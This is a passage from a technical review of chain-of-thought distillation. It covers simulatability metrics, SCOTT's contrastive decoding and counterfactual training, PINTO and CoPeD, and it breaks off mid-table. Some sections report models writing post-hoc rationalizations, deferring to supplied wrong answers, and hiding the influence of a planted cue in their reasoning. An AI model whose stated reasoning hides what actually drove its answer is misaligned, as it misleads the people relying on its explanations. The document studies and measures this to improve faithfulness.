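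Hase and colleagues also found that models scored higher on LAS when they wrote an explanation for a given answer than when they worked from the question alone. On CommonsenseQA, one design scored 10.32 with the answer and 3.76 without it, while human explanations scored 14.73. In this design, the model explains each option without being told which is correct. This suggests that seeing an answer helps a model argue for it, but LAS doesn't measure whether anyone could have found the argument without the answer. For example, the line "89 × 97 = 8,633" would help a simulator without showing how to derive the result.

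Wang and colleagues report their results as LAS, but the formula in their paper is the raw difference. If they made no adjustment, a decoding method could score higher because its rationales mention the answer more often. To test a teacher's consistency, they measure how much its rationales help the simulator predict the gold answer. To test a student's faithfulness, they have the simulator predict the student's own answer, right or wrong. Hase and colleagues likewise predict the explaining model's own output.

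A high gain can even be a bad sign. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure, probabilistic anchoring, in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. It is the fraction by which the rationale reduces the answer's surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, averaged over the answer's tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/16 without the rationale and 1/2 with it, the surprisal falls from 4 bits to 1, and the score is 0.75. They expect valid reasoning to make the answer more predictable, but they suspect that a rationale with a very high score mostly restates the answer.

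Checking a rationale for the answer's words doesn't show whether it supports the answer either. When Peng and colleagues told a teacher not to reveal the answer until the end, its rationales shared fewer words with the answer. But seeing the answer had a larger effect on the teacher's certainty about each next token, and students trained on those rationales became less accurate.

### Giving the teacher a wrong answer

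In July 2026, Ma and colleagues tested how much a teacher relies on the answer in its prompt. They replaced the correct answer with a random wrong option and had the teacher write out its reasoning. The teacher finished with that wrong option on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions.

Some matches would occur by chance. If a teacher ignores the supplied answer, gets a fraction *a* of the questions right and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, it will land on the supplied one at a rate of

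$$\frac{1 - a}{C - 1}$$

where *C* is the number of options. With four options and an accuracy of 60%, that is 13.3%. The chance levels for this teacher were 13.3% in science and 14.0% in biology. Ma and colleagues also ran a teacher that had learned the task from training examples and had no answer in its prompt. It picked the wrong option 15.9% of the time in science and 12.5% in biology, about what chance predicts. The samples are small, and each of the two high rates has a margin of error of about 15 points, but that still leaves them far above chance.

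The experiment shows that the teacher often adopts the answer it is given, even when that answer is wrong. It doesn't show that the teacher explains correct answers badly, because Ma and colleagues counted final answers and didn't grade the reasoning. A teacher that adopts a correct answer may still write a valid derivation, as PaLM seems to have done when it used the target to fix a single faulty step.

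Deference makes the correctness filter less informative. If a teacher works without the answer and gets a difficult sum right, that is some evidence that its steps were right. A teacher that defers to the answer it was shown would probably have ended with that answer whatever its steps were, so the match is much weaker evidence.

Ma and colleagues' main experiments use a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a stronger teacher might reject a wrong answer more often. They did not run the test on mathematics, where they expect the problem to be worst.

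Showing a teacher the answer may change its explanation little when it would have found the answer anyway. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), teachers explained how persuasive images were, once with the correct label and once without it. When a teacher judged an image correctly without the label, its two rationales were about 92% similar on two automatic measures of meaning. These measures mainly detect shared content, so they can miss a reversed conclusion or a skipped step. The comparison also leaves out every image the teacher judged wrongly, which are the cases where a rescue pipeline would supply the label.

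## Contrastive decoding, which favours words that depend on the answer

GPT-3's remarks about aloe, cells and atoms would have fitted the answer "no" as well as "yes". Wang and colleagues designed the teacher's half of SCOTT to avoid such filler. Their method, contrastive decoding, favours a possible next word if it is more likely when the prompt contains the gold answer than when the answer is wrong or missing.

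### Two prompts for one rationale

The method uses two prompts. Both start with the same worked examples, each with a question, its gold answer and an explanation written by a person, and both end with the same new question and an answer to it. The answer is the gold answer, a\*, in one prompt and a perturbed answer, a′, in the other. The perturbed answer is either an empty string or a wrong answer. For a yes/no question, the wrong answer is the opposite of the gold one. For a multiple-choice question, it is a randomly chosen wrong option.

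The teacher then produces a single rationale, one token at a time.

1. The teacher reads each prompt followed by the rationale so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. This gives two probabilities for each token *t*.
2. A program calculates how much the gold answer raises the token's probability:

$$G(t) = \log P(t \mid a^*) - \log P(t \mid a')$$

3. The program adds *G*(*t*) to log *P*(*t* | a\*) and picks the token with the highest total.
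4. It appends that token to the rationale in both prompts and starts again.

Both prompts always contain the same partial rationale, so any difference between the two probabilities comes from the answer. Suppose there are two candidates for the next token:

| Token | Probability with gold answer | Probability with wrong answer | log *P* with gold answer | *G* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | −1.20 | 0.07 | −1.13 |
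| B | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.61 | 1.61 | 0.00 |

Greedy decoding uses only the first column of probabilities and picks A. Contrastive decoding picks B, which is five times as likely with the gold answer as with the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect by asking whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With greedy decoding, the teacher wrote that the back is part of the body and not a fruit, and concluded that the person would not enjoy it. With the wrong answer as the contrast, it wrote that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain wouldn't be able to pick strawberries.

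### What the score measures

Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, use the same ratio for a different purpose and give it a helpful interpretation. By Bayes' rule, *G* is the amount that a token raises a reader's belief in the gold answer, minus the amount that it raises belief in the wrong one:

$$G(t) = \log \frac{P(a^* \mid r, t)}{P(a^* \mid r)} - \log \frac{P(a' \mid r, t)}{P(a' \mid r)}$$

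Here *r* is the question and the rationale so far. If a reader considered only the two answers and thought them equally likely, token B would raise the probability of the gold answer from 50% to 83%, and token A would raise it only to 52%.

Summing *G* over a whole rationale gives the total shift in the odds from the wrong answer to the gold one, which is close to what simulatability measures. A method that favours a high *G* should therefore do well on simulatability almost by design. It should also favour words that state the answer, since few words depend more on it.

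The interpretation also suggests why a wrong answer might make a better contrast than an empty string. Any answer in the prompt changes how a model writes. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao et al., 2026) measured how much showing a model a correct solution changed the log-probability of each token in the model's own attempts. The average change was 0.263 for stylistic words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but only 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. A wrong solution causes some of the same changes in style, so subtracting its effect removes part of them, which an empty string can't do. Using an empty string may also penalize good reasons, because a teacher that can work out the answer will give those reasons a high probability without seeing it.

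### Rare words and the missing cut-off

The total in step 3 counts log *P*(*t* | a\*) twice, so it simplifies to

$$\log \frac{P(t \mid a^*)^2}{P(t \mid a')}$$

The rule squares each token's probability under the gold answer, divides by its probability under the wrong answer, and picks the token with the highest score. Token A scores 0.09 / 0.28 = 0.32 and token B scores 0.04 / 0.04 = 1. A third token with a probability of one in a thousand under the gold answer and one in two million under the wrong answer would score 2 and be picked over both, although the teacher gives it a very low probability.

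Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) had already met this problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, the method that SCOTT adapts. They scored each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small model given the same text, because faults such as repetition are more common in small models. In one example, the meaningless token "NetMessage" scored higher than the correct continuation, "1961". "NetMessage" had a probability of only three in a billion under the large model, but its probability under the small model was tens of thousands of times lower.

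Their solution was to consider only tokens to which the large model gives at least one-tenth of the probability it gives the most likely token. If A is the most likely token in the example above, the cut-off is 0.03, which keeps B and excludes the one-in-a-thousand token.

Wang and colleagues don't describe such a cut-off. Their formula offers some protection because it squares the probability under the gold answer. "NetMessage" would score about 0.0001, while "1961", which had a probability of 0.1 under the large model, would score at least 0.01. But the one-in-a-thousand token shows that this protection is incomplete.

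The formula is also in some doubt, because an earlier version of the SCOTT paper adds *G* to the probability itself instead of its logarithm. That version makes the problem much worse, since the probability can contribute at most 1 to the total and *G* has no upper limit. The one-in-a-thousand token would then score 7.6, against 1.8 for token B. Both versions of the paper report the same human ratings, so the change is probably a correction to the formula rather than the result of a new experiment. Anyone reproducing the method should check which formula the released code uses and whether it has a cut-off.

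The strength of the contrast is another choice. *Chain-of-Thought Augmentation with Logit Contrast for Enhanced Reasoning in Language Models* (2024) contrasts a prompt that includes worked reasoning with one that has less context, and uses a more general formula:

$$\frac{P(t \mid \text{full prompt})^{\alpha+1}}{P(t \mid \text{reduced prompt})^{\alpha}}$$

When α is 0, this is ordinary decoding, and when α is 1, it has the same form as SCOTT's rule. In the two-token example, B scores higher than A once α exceeds about 0.26, so a much weaker contrast would make the same choice with less risk from rare tokens. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2024), an earlier version of that paper, reports improvements that were not yet stable across datasets and models.

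### Results with GPT-NeoX

Wang and colleagues tested their teacher, GPT-NeoX (released in 2022), on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, CREAK (true/false claims about people, places and things) and QASC (eight-option questions that require combining facts). They measured simulatability with a fine-tuned T5-large as the simulator. The table gives the simulator's accuracy gain in percentage points.

| Dataset | Human rationales | Greedy decoding | Contrast with empty answer | Contrast with wrong answer |
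|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.5 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 21.1 |
| StrategyQA | 15.2 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| CREAK | 15.7 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| QASC | 45.6 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Contrasting with a wrong answer gave the highest score on every dataset, between 3.6 and 12.3 points above greedy decoding, and contrasting with an empty answer came second. Greedy rationales scored lower than human ones on CommonsenseQA and QASC but higher on the other two datasets, so Wang and colleagues' statement that greedy rationales are less consistent than human ones is true only of the first two.

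The comparison with people is probably a poor measure of who reasons better. The paper's formula doesn't correct for leakage, so a person who gives the relevant facts and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion is at a disadvantage. Leakage may matter less in the comparison between decoding methods, since all five greedy rationales in the paper's appendix also state their conclusion, but five hand-picked examples aren't enough to be sure.

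Human ratings are a useful second check because they don't depend on a simulator. Three annotators judged rationales for StrategyQA on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Is the rationale... | Greedy decoding | Contrast with empty answer | Contrast with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical? | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| adding new information? | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| supporting the answer? | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

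The methods rank in the same order as they do for simulatability, and grammar is only very slightly worse. However, the evaluation covered only 100 rationales. Even if that means 100 from each method, the standard error of a difference between two methods could be as high as 7 points. The rise in support from 0.48 to 0.63 is about twice that, but the 5-point gap between the two kinds of contrast could easily be chance. Agreement among the annotators was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 (on a scale like that of Krippendorff's alpha). The best method still scored only 0.63 for support, so many of its rationales failed to justify the answer that the teacher had been given.

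### Support from a false premise

The appendix shows how the contrast can correct a rationale. The teacher, GPT-NeoX, called Sam Harris a Hindu in its greedy rationale about Harris and Shiva. "Hindu" would be a natural word if the answer were "yes", so contrasting with "yes" should lower its score. With either contrast, the teacher wrote that Harris is an atheist. It also gave a good reason why the US Constitution might offend PETA: the document is written on an animal product.

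The example about pickles and high blood pressure is less reassuring. With the empty answer as the contrast, GPT-NeoX wrote that pickles are acidic and that acidic foods are not good for easing hypertension. Both claims support the answer and add information that isn't in the question. But the second is false as a general rule, since tomatoes and citrus fruit are acidic too, and the problem with pickles is their salt.

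With the wrong answer as the contrast, the teacher did mention salt, so the topic depended on the answer as intended. It gave the recommended daily intake of sodium as 2,400 mg and the amount in a dozen pickles as about 0.5 g. The pickle figure is far too low, as a single large dill pickle can contain more. It also doesn't support the conclusion, because 0.5 g is only about a fifth of the daily intake.

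The formula does not measure whether a statement is true. A false statement scores well if the teacher assigns it a high probability given the gold answer and a low probability given the other one. The method works just as well for a wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues swap the answers to produce the rationales for wrong answers that they need to train the student. Ma and colleagues found that teachers often adopt a wrong answer placed in their prompt, and contrastive decoding strengthens any influence that answer has on the text.

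Contrastive decoding could also do harm where the student needs to learn how to search for an answer. Suppose the question asks which two primes multiply to 8,633. A sentence that rules out 7 as a factor is about equally likely whichever answer is in the prompt, so its *G* is close to zero. The token "89" is much more likely when the prompt contains 89 and 97, so the method may favour it from the first line. Lee and colleagues traced most of the harm from answer-conditioned chains in mathematics to those that state the known answer early. Wang and colleagues tested contrastive decoding only on questions about facts and everyday knowledge, where rationales are two or three sentences long and involve little search.

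### Costs

Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation because the teacher must process two prompts for every token. The extra computation was manageable for the short rationales of 2023, but it is larger for chains that run to thousands of words.

The developer also needs the teacher's probabilities under both prompts, which the owners of proprietary models often withhold. If a service returns only a short list of the most likely tokens for each prompt, a token on one list may be missing from the other. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-NeoX because they could run it themselves and see every probability.

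For multiple-choice questions, the result also depends on which wrong option the program happens to pick. If it picks "mouth" for the grape question, the method favours words that distinguish a grocery cart from a mouth. Saying that people put food in a cart before eating it might distinguish the two, but it would be a poor reason to prefer the cart to a fruit basket.

### The same ratio as a training signal

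In 2026, several groups used SCOTT's ratio to score reasoning that a model had already written. After the model attempts a problem, one copy of it is shown a correct solution and another is shown a wrong one, and each assigns probabilities to the tokens of the attempt. Training raises or lowers each token's probability partly according to its *G*. None of these experiments repeats SCOTT's test of writing rationales for a separate student, but they show whether a wrong answer adds useful information to a right one.

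Pan and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen3-4B. In their own method, adding wrong solutions raised average accuracy from 74.8% to 78.4% in mathematics and from 61.5% to 68.2% on logic puzzles. In two existing methods, it raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. They also found that a single wrong solution is a noisy contrast, because a model can go wrong in many ways. Using one instead of averaging over four lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in mathematics and 3.8 in logic. SCOTT uses one wrong answer, so its multiple-choice rationales might benefit from averaging too.

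Heakl and colleagues report a similar gain on visual mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.56% with the contrast and 58.51% with a method that uses only the correct answer. But the contrastive run used a learning rate five times as high, so the contrast may not explain the whole difference. Scoring finished text is much faster than writing it with two prompts, since a model can process all the tokens at once. The two extra passes added 36 minutes to a training run of about six hours.

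In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that *G* identifies the right words. They trained Qwen3-4B to sort words into groups of anagrams, using the contrast as the only training signal. After 50 steps, its accuracy on the training problems was 85.5%, compared with 62.2% when they shuffled the scores among the tokens of each response. Shuffling changes only which token receives which score, so that accounts for the difference.

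The contrast can also be based on the question instead of the answer. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) compares a teacher given the complete question with one given a partly masked version. This favours steps that depend on the question, which the student will still have when it works alone. In 60 cases where a student's next step was wrong, the teacher with the complete question ranked a flawed step above a valid one 49 times. Adding the contrast at a strength of 0.2 reduced this to 27, while a random contrast reduced it only to 46.

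## Counterfactual training, which ties the student's answer to its rationale

A student can write a sound rationale and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a student trained on ChatGPT's reasoning. The question described a fuchsia dog leash and asked whether it was turquoise. The student wrote that the leash was fuchsia and then answered "yes".

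Ordinary fine-tuning lets the student learn to ignore its rationale. The rationale comes before the answer and can influence it, but the training data pair each question with only one answer. If the question alone is enough to predict that answer, the student can get a low loss on the answer tokens without using the rationale. Wang and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. They think bad rationales encourage it, because a student that has to answer a question about petroleum after some facts about atoms learns that its answers don't depend on what it has just written. Contrastive decoding gives the student better rationales but doesn't make the student use them.

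Reading a student's output rarely reveals the shortcut. The dog leash example does only because the rationale and the answer disagree. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, point out that a rationale that led to an answer and one made up to fit it can end in the same answer, so a correctness filter keeps both. Telling them apart requires changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

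### Two answers to one question

SCOTT's second technique, the counterfactual objective, builds such a change into the training data.

1. The developer picks a wrong answer, a′, in the same way as for contrastive decoding.
2. The teacher's prompt presents a′ as correct, and the teacher writes a rationale for it, r′, by contrastive decoding.
3. The developer gives the student the question and r′, as if the student had written r′ itself, and trains it to output a′.

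The grape question would produce two training examples like these:

| | Ordinary example | Counterfactual example |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | [Factual] | [Counterfactual] |
| Question | Where do you put your grapes just before checking out? | Where do you put your grapes just before checking out? |
| Rationale | Shoppers carry their goods to the till in a cart. | Grapes are fruit, and people keep fruit in a fruit basket. |
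| Answer | grocery cart | fruit basket |
| Text the student learns to produce | rationale and answer | answer only |

The loss on the ordinary example is the usual one, where *y* stands for the tokens of the rationale followed by those of the gold answer:

$$L_{\text{factual}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss on the counterfactual example covers only the tokens of the wrong answer:

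$$L_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(a'_t \mid q, r', a'_1, \ldots, a'_{t-1})$$

The total loss is the sum of the two. The second loss excludes r′, so the student learns which answer to give after reading an argument for a wrong answer, but does not learn to write such arguments.

The question alone no longer determines the answer. The same question is paired with both "grocery cart" and "fruit basket", so a student that ignored the rationales would have no basis for choosing between them.

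Wang and colleagues put the tags at the start of both the student's input and its output to avoid confusing it about the task. But on a yes/no question, the tags could let the student satisfy both losses without reading any rationale, by giving the usual answer after [Factual] and the opposite one after [Counterfactual]. This doesn't work with five options, because the tag doesn't show which of the four wrong answers the rationale supports. Even then, the student could read the rationale only after [Counterfactual] and still answer from the question alone after [Factual]. The method works only if the habit of reading the rationale carries over to ordinary questions, which has to be tested experimentally.

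### Results with T5-3B

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the four datasets they had used to test the teacher, and averaged the results over five runs. They measured faithfulness by simulatability, with the simulator predicting the student's own answer. Students trained on contrastive rationales generally scored higher than those trained on greedy ones, and the counterfactual loss raised the scores further. All of the distilled students had similar accuracy.

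That comparison doesn't include a student trained on answers alone. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, does, with a smaller student, T5-base. The student that wrote a rationale before answering was 2 to 8 points less accurate than the student that only answered. A student trained to be faithful may therefore be no less accurate than students distilled in other ways, but less accurate than one trained without rationales.

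In the SCOTT experiments, the student trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate than the others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to human rationales supporting their answers less well, which makes the student rely more on the shortcut, and the shortcut works on these datasets. Their measurements only partly fit this explanation. On CommonsenseQA and QASC, greedy rationales were less consistent with their answers than human ones, so the explanation predicts that the student trained on greedy rationales would be the most accurate there.

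Simulatability is also an indirect test, because a rationale that ends "Thus, workers at Nissan's headquarters eat with chopsticks" makes the student's answer easy to predict whether or not the student used that rationale. Two more tests, on CommonsenseQA and CREAK, changed the rationale and measured the effect on the student.

In the first test, a program replaced half of the tokens in the student's rationale with random ones and had the student answer again. A student that relies on its rationale should become less accurate. The student trained on human rationales lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so it was mostly answering from the question. Accuracy dropped more for students trained on contrastive rationales than for those trained on greedy ones, and counterfactual training made the drop larger still. This shows that the rationale affects the student's answer, although random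 tokens might simply confuse the student. Replacing the rationale with a fluent argument for a particular wrong answer would have been a stricter test.

The second test replaced the student's rationale with one the teacher wrote for the gold answer. Accuracy rose most for students with counterfactual training. Students trained on human rationales gained less, even when the replacement was a human rationale.

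Even ordinary students don't seem to ignore their rationales entirely. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) reports on three small models trained on rationales with their words shuffled. When the shuffled rationale came after the answer, the models scored between 67% and 81%, about the same as with intact rationales. When it came before the answer, they scored between 19% and 45%. The position should have mattered much less if the rationale had no influence on the answer, though learning to write nonsense may also have disrupted the students in other ways.

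Wang and colleagues also compared students of several sizes. The larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they were better at answering without the rationale. Counterfactual training helped at every size.

The trend is less steady in later tests of large models. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) swapped a model's chain for one written for a slightly different question and measured how far accuracy fell. On GSM8K, it fell by 56 points for ChatGPT and only 21 for GPT-4, the stronger model. On StrategyQA, GPT-4's accuracy fell more, by 40 points compared with 15 for ChatGPT.

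### Lower confidence, and explanations that change with the label

SCOTT trains the student to give a different answer when the rationale changes. PINTO, an earlier method, trains a model to make less confident predictions when the rationale is missing or damaged. In PINTO, GPT-NeoX writes a rationale for every answer option without being shown which option is correct. T5-base then uses these rationales to assign each option a probability.

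For part of the training, a program hides the rationales or replaces 30% of their tokens at random. It also softens the target. Normally the target gives the gold answer a probability of 1 and every other option 0. With damaged rationales, the target for option *a* is

$$Q'(a) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,Q(a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the normal target, *n* is the number of options and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. With five options and ε = 0.5, the gold answer gets 60% and each of the others 10%.

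The table compares this with ordinary training on the same rationales. For LAS, the simulator predicts the model's own answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, PINTO | LAS, ordinary training | LAS, PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 59.5 | 61.7 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| StrategyQA | 57.1 | 60.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.7 | 58.9 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| QASC | 37.5 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 39.0 |

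Both measures improved on all four datasets, though only slightly on QASC. Wang, Chan and colleagues also tested the models with rationales written for unrelated questions. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered PINTO's accuracy by 2.6 points and the ordinary model's by 0.9. PINTO's drop, though small, removed most of its gain from rationales, leaving it at 59.1%, close to the 58.7% of a model trained without them. PINTO seems to use a relevant rationale and to rely on the question when the rationale is useless, which is arguably better than following a useless rationale.

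The main drawback is that PINTO needs the 20-billion-parameter model every time someone asks a question. SCOTT's student writes its own rationale.

Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, worked on the opposite link, from the answer to the explanation. One of their two teachers predicts the answer, or label, and the other receives the question and that label and writes an explanation. They wanted to stop the second teacher from writing the same explanation whatever the label was. Their masked-label regularization hides the label and trains the teacher to be as uncertain as possible about the explanation:

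$$L = L_{\text{explanation}} - \lambda H(e \mid q)$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the explanation *e* given only the question *q*. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The setting λ is 0.0001.

A student then learned from both teachers. Veerubhotla and colleagues forced it to explain each possible label in turn and measured the share of questions for which all the explanations were different. Averaged over three datasets, this share rose from 78.4% without the regularization to 88.7% with it. The explanations did not clearly become more useful to a simulator. They report that the average score rose from 7.62 to 7.88, but the three scores used to calculate the 7.62 have an average of 8.23, so either the reported average or one of the scores is wrong. On natural language inference, the score fell from 6.01 to 4.54.

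Two explanations can differ even if both are bad. This student also gives its answer before its explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Masked-label regularization can make an explanation fit its answer better, but it can't make the answer depend on the explanation.

### Following a false rationale

Even if counterfactual training succeeds completely and the student's answer always follows from its rationale, the rationale can still be false. A student that followed GPT-NeoX's argument about acidic foods and high blood pressure would answer correctly about pickles but not about tomatoes.

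The medical study *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found this combination in newer students. Distillation made a model's answers more accurate but its reasoning less factual. The student seems to have relied on its reasoning more after distillation, even though it got more of the facts wrong. The average probability of its answer before any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and it settled on an answer later in the chain. This is evidence against the explanation that the student chose an answer first and then wrote claims to support it.

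A rationale that is faithful in this sense also does not have to describe how the model reached its conclusion. The counterfactual loss covers only the step from the written rationale to the answer. If the rationale ends by stating a conclusion, the student can learn to copy it and ignore the argument. The student then takes a shortcut from the question to the rationale's conclusion. It would still pass the test, because replacing the rationale would change its answer.

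Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a definition of faithfulness that catches some of these cases. They add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A model may adopt the professor's answer and write an argument that supports it but never mentions the professor. They call a rationale faithful if a second model can use it to predict what the first would answer without the cue. Training models to meet this definition improved the detection of such influence by about 35 points, but improved prediction on more general changes to the question by only 2. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it.

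SCOTT trains the student to follow false rationales, and only the tag marks them as false. In ordinary use, no tag marks the student's own rationale as false when it is wrong. If the habit of following rationales carries over from one tag to the other, as the method requires, the student will also follow its own mistakes, whereas a less faithful student might ignore them and answer correctly from the question.

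A model is sometimes right not to follow a rationale. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it altered chains of reasoning. One of their questions was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered chain stated that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea, which is no reason to change an answer about Vulcan.

Wang and colleagues see an advantage in tying the answer to the rationale, because a person can then correct the student by editing the rationale. As evidence, they report that the student does better when the teacher's rationales replace its own. But the teacher had seen the gold answer when it wrote those replacements, and many of its rationales state their conclusion outright. The experiment shows that the student gives the correct answer when someone supplies an argument for it, which is of limited use to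 a person who doesn't know the answer. A more convincing test would correct a single false premise, such as the claim that Sam Harris is a Hindu, and leave the student to work out the rest.

A more modest benefit of making the answer depend on the rationale is that a reader who finds a mistake in the rationale has reason to doubt the answer. If the student ignores its rationale, such a mistake is little evidence about whether the answer is right.

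### Training the student to correct mistakes

Xie and colleagues also use false rationales, but their method, CoPeD, trains the student to repair them. It has two tasks. In the first, the student reads a question and writes a correct rationale, a statement that the rationale is right, and the answer. In the second, it reads a question, a wrong rationale and a statement that the rationale is wrong, and writes a correct rationale. Xie and colleagues also give more weight to training examples where the student's losses for the rationale and the answer are low and close to each other, because they assume the rationales in these examples support their answers better.

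The students were LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and the main test was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks that include logic and arithmetic.

| Training method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 58.5 | 72.5 |
| SCOTT | 43.1 | 31.9 |
| CoPeD | 69.8 | 75.2 |

SCOTT's scores are far below those of ordinary distillation, which contradicts the earlier finding that SCOTT doesn't reduce accuracy. The comparison may be unfair, because Xie and colleagues took some of their baseline figures from another paper and the teacher was ChatGPT. Contrastive decoding needs probabilities that are hard to get from a proprietary model, so these students may have been trained with only the counterfactual half of the method. Still, the evidence that SCOTT preserves accuracy comes from four datasets about facts and everyday knowledge, and these results are a reason not to assume the same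 for harder reasoning.

CoPeD's rationales also supported the student's answers more often, 81.2% of the time compared with 74.2% for ordinary distillation, as judged by ChatGPT and GPT-4. This measures whether the rationale and answer are consistent, not whether the answer depended on the rationale.

The student didn't learn to recognise its own mistakes. When Xie and colleagues had it check each rationale and rewrite the ones it judged wrong, its accuracy didn't change significantly. When they told it which rationales had led to wrong answers, it rewrote them and got 15% to 30% of those questions right. But identifying those rationales requires the gold answers, which aren't available when the student is in use.

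### The shortcut in current students

Newer distilled students seem to depend heavily on their own reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compares the answer a model gives before reasoning with the one it gives after. Models distilled from reasoning models changed their answer in 65% of cases, often from wrong to right, compared with about 25% for ordinary instruction-trained models and for non-distilled reasoning models. These students may already have the link between rationale and answer that SCOTT tries to create.

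The reasoning itself can still fail to reflect the evidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, asked Qwen3-4B questions about scientific papers, then edited one passage in each paper so that it supported a different answer. Before distillation, the model kept its old answer after the edit on 20.1% of the questions it had got right with the original paper. After fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning chains that had passed a correctness filter, this rate rose to 29.6%, although accuracy on the original papers also rose, from 49.0% to 51.4%. Training on answers alone raised the rate to 23.7%.

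The rate was highest, at 35.8%, after on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. This method did the most harm on questions where the student had already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. It raised the rate by about 20 points where that preference was strongest and about 5 points where it was weakest.

Xu and colleagues' remedy applies SCOTT's idea to documents. Each question comes with two versions of a paper that support different answers, and the student learns to prefer the answer that fits the version in front of it. This cut the rate from 35.8% to 25.9% and lowered accuracy on the original papers by only half a point. Following a document is safer than following a rationale the student made up, since someone who asks what a paper reports wants the student to go by the paper. Xu and colleagues caution that the document may be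 false, so they don't regard following it as a general test of trustworthiness.

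## Why showing the answer changes what is sampled

Counterfactual training changes how a student uses a rationale. Probability theory gives a fairly exact rule for the separate problem of choosing which rationales to train on. The model should learn from rationales it would write without seeing the answer, each weighted by how often it leads to the gold answer. Sampling rationales without showing the answer, then keeping those that reach the gold answer, produces this distribution, but sampling from a prompt that contains the answer generally doesn't.

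### The rationale as a hidden variable

A dataset of questions and gold answers doesn't record the reasoning in between. Statisticians call an unrecorded quantity like this a hidden or latent variable, and Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the rationale as one. The chance that a model gives the gold answer *a*\* to a question *q* is a sum over every rationale *r* it might write:

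$$p(a^* \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a^* \mid q, r)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes *r* when it sees only the question. The second is the chance that it then gives the gold answer.

Training to raise this total means making some rationales more likely. The mathematics also determines how much each one should count, which is its share of the posterior:

$$p(r \mid q, a^*) = \frac{p(r \mid q)\, p(a^* \mid q, r)}{p(a^* \mid q)}$$

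A rationale has a large share of the posterior only if the model is reasonably likely to write it from the question alone and it is likely to lead to the correct answer. The line "89 × 97 = 8,633" leads to the right answer every time, but a model that has only the question almost never begins with it. If the model can sometimes find the factors by searching, rationales that find them this way will make up most of the posterior.

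*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains why answer-blind sampling with a correctness filter draws from this posterior. The model writes a rationale *r* with probability *p*(*r* | *q*), and the filter keeps it with probability *p*(*a*\* | *q*, *r*). The rationale therefore enters the dataset at a rate equal to their product, which is the numerator of the formula.

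A teacher that reads the gold answer and then explains it samples from a different distribution, *T*(*r* | *q*, *a*\*). This distribution depends on what the teacher's training has made likely after such a prompt, and it need not match the posterior. Yao and colleagues point out the difference, which is easy to miss because many papers write both distributions as *p*(*r* | *q*, *a*\*).

When the teacher and student are separate models, filtering yields samples from the teacher's posterior. The theory doesn't guarantee that these samples are the best training material for a different student, but a model that hadn't seen the answer wrote all of them.

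### What the filter lets through

Suppose a model without the answer writes three kinds of rationale for four-option questions. Some are sound, most are guesses, and in a very few the model states the gold answer at the start and then writes reasoning that leads to it. The last column repeats the calculation for questions with numerical answers, where a guess is correct only 1% of the time.

| Kind of rationale | Share before filtering | Reaches the gold answer | Share after filtering | Share after filtering, 1% guess rate |
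|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 95% | 62% | 97% |
| Guess | 69.9% | 25% | 38% | 2.4% |
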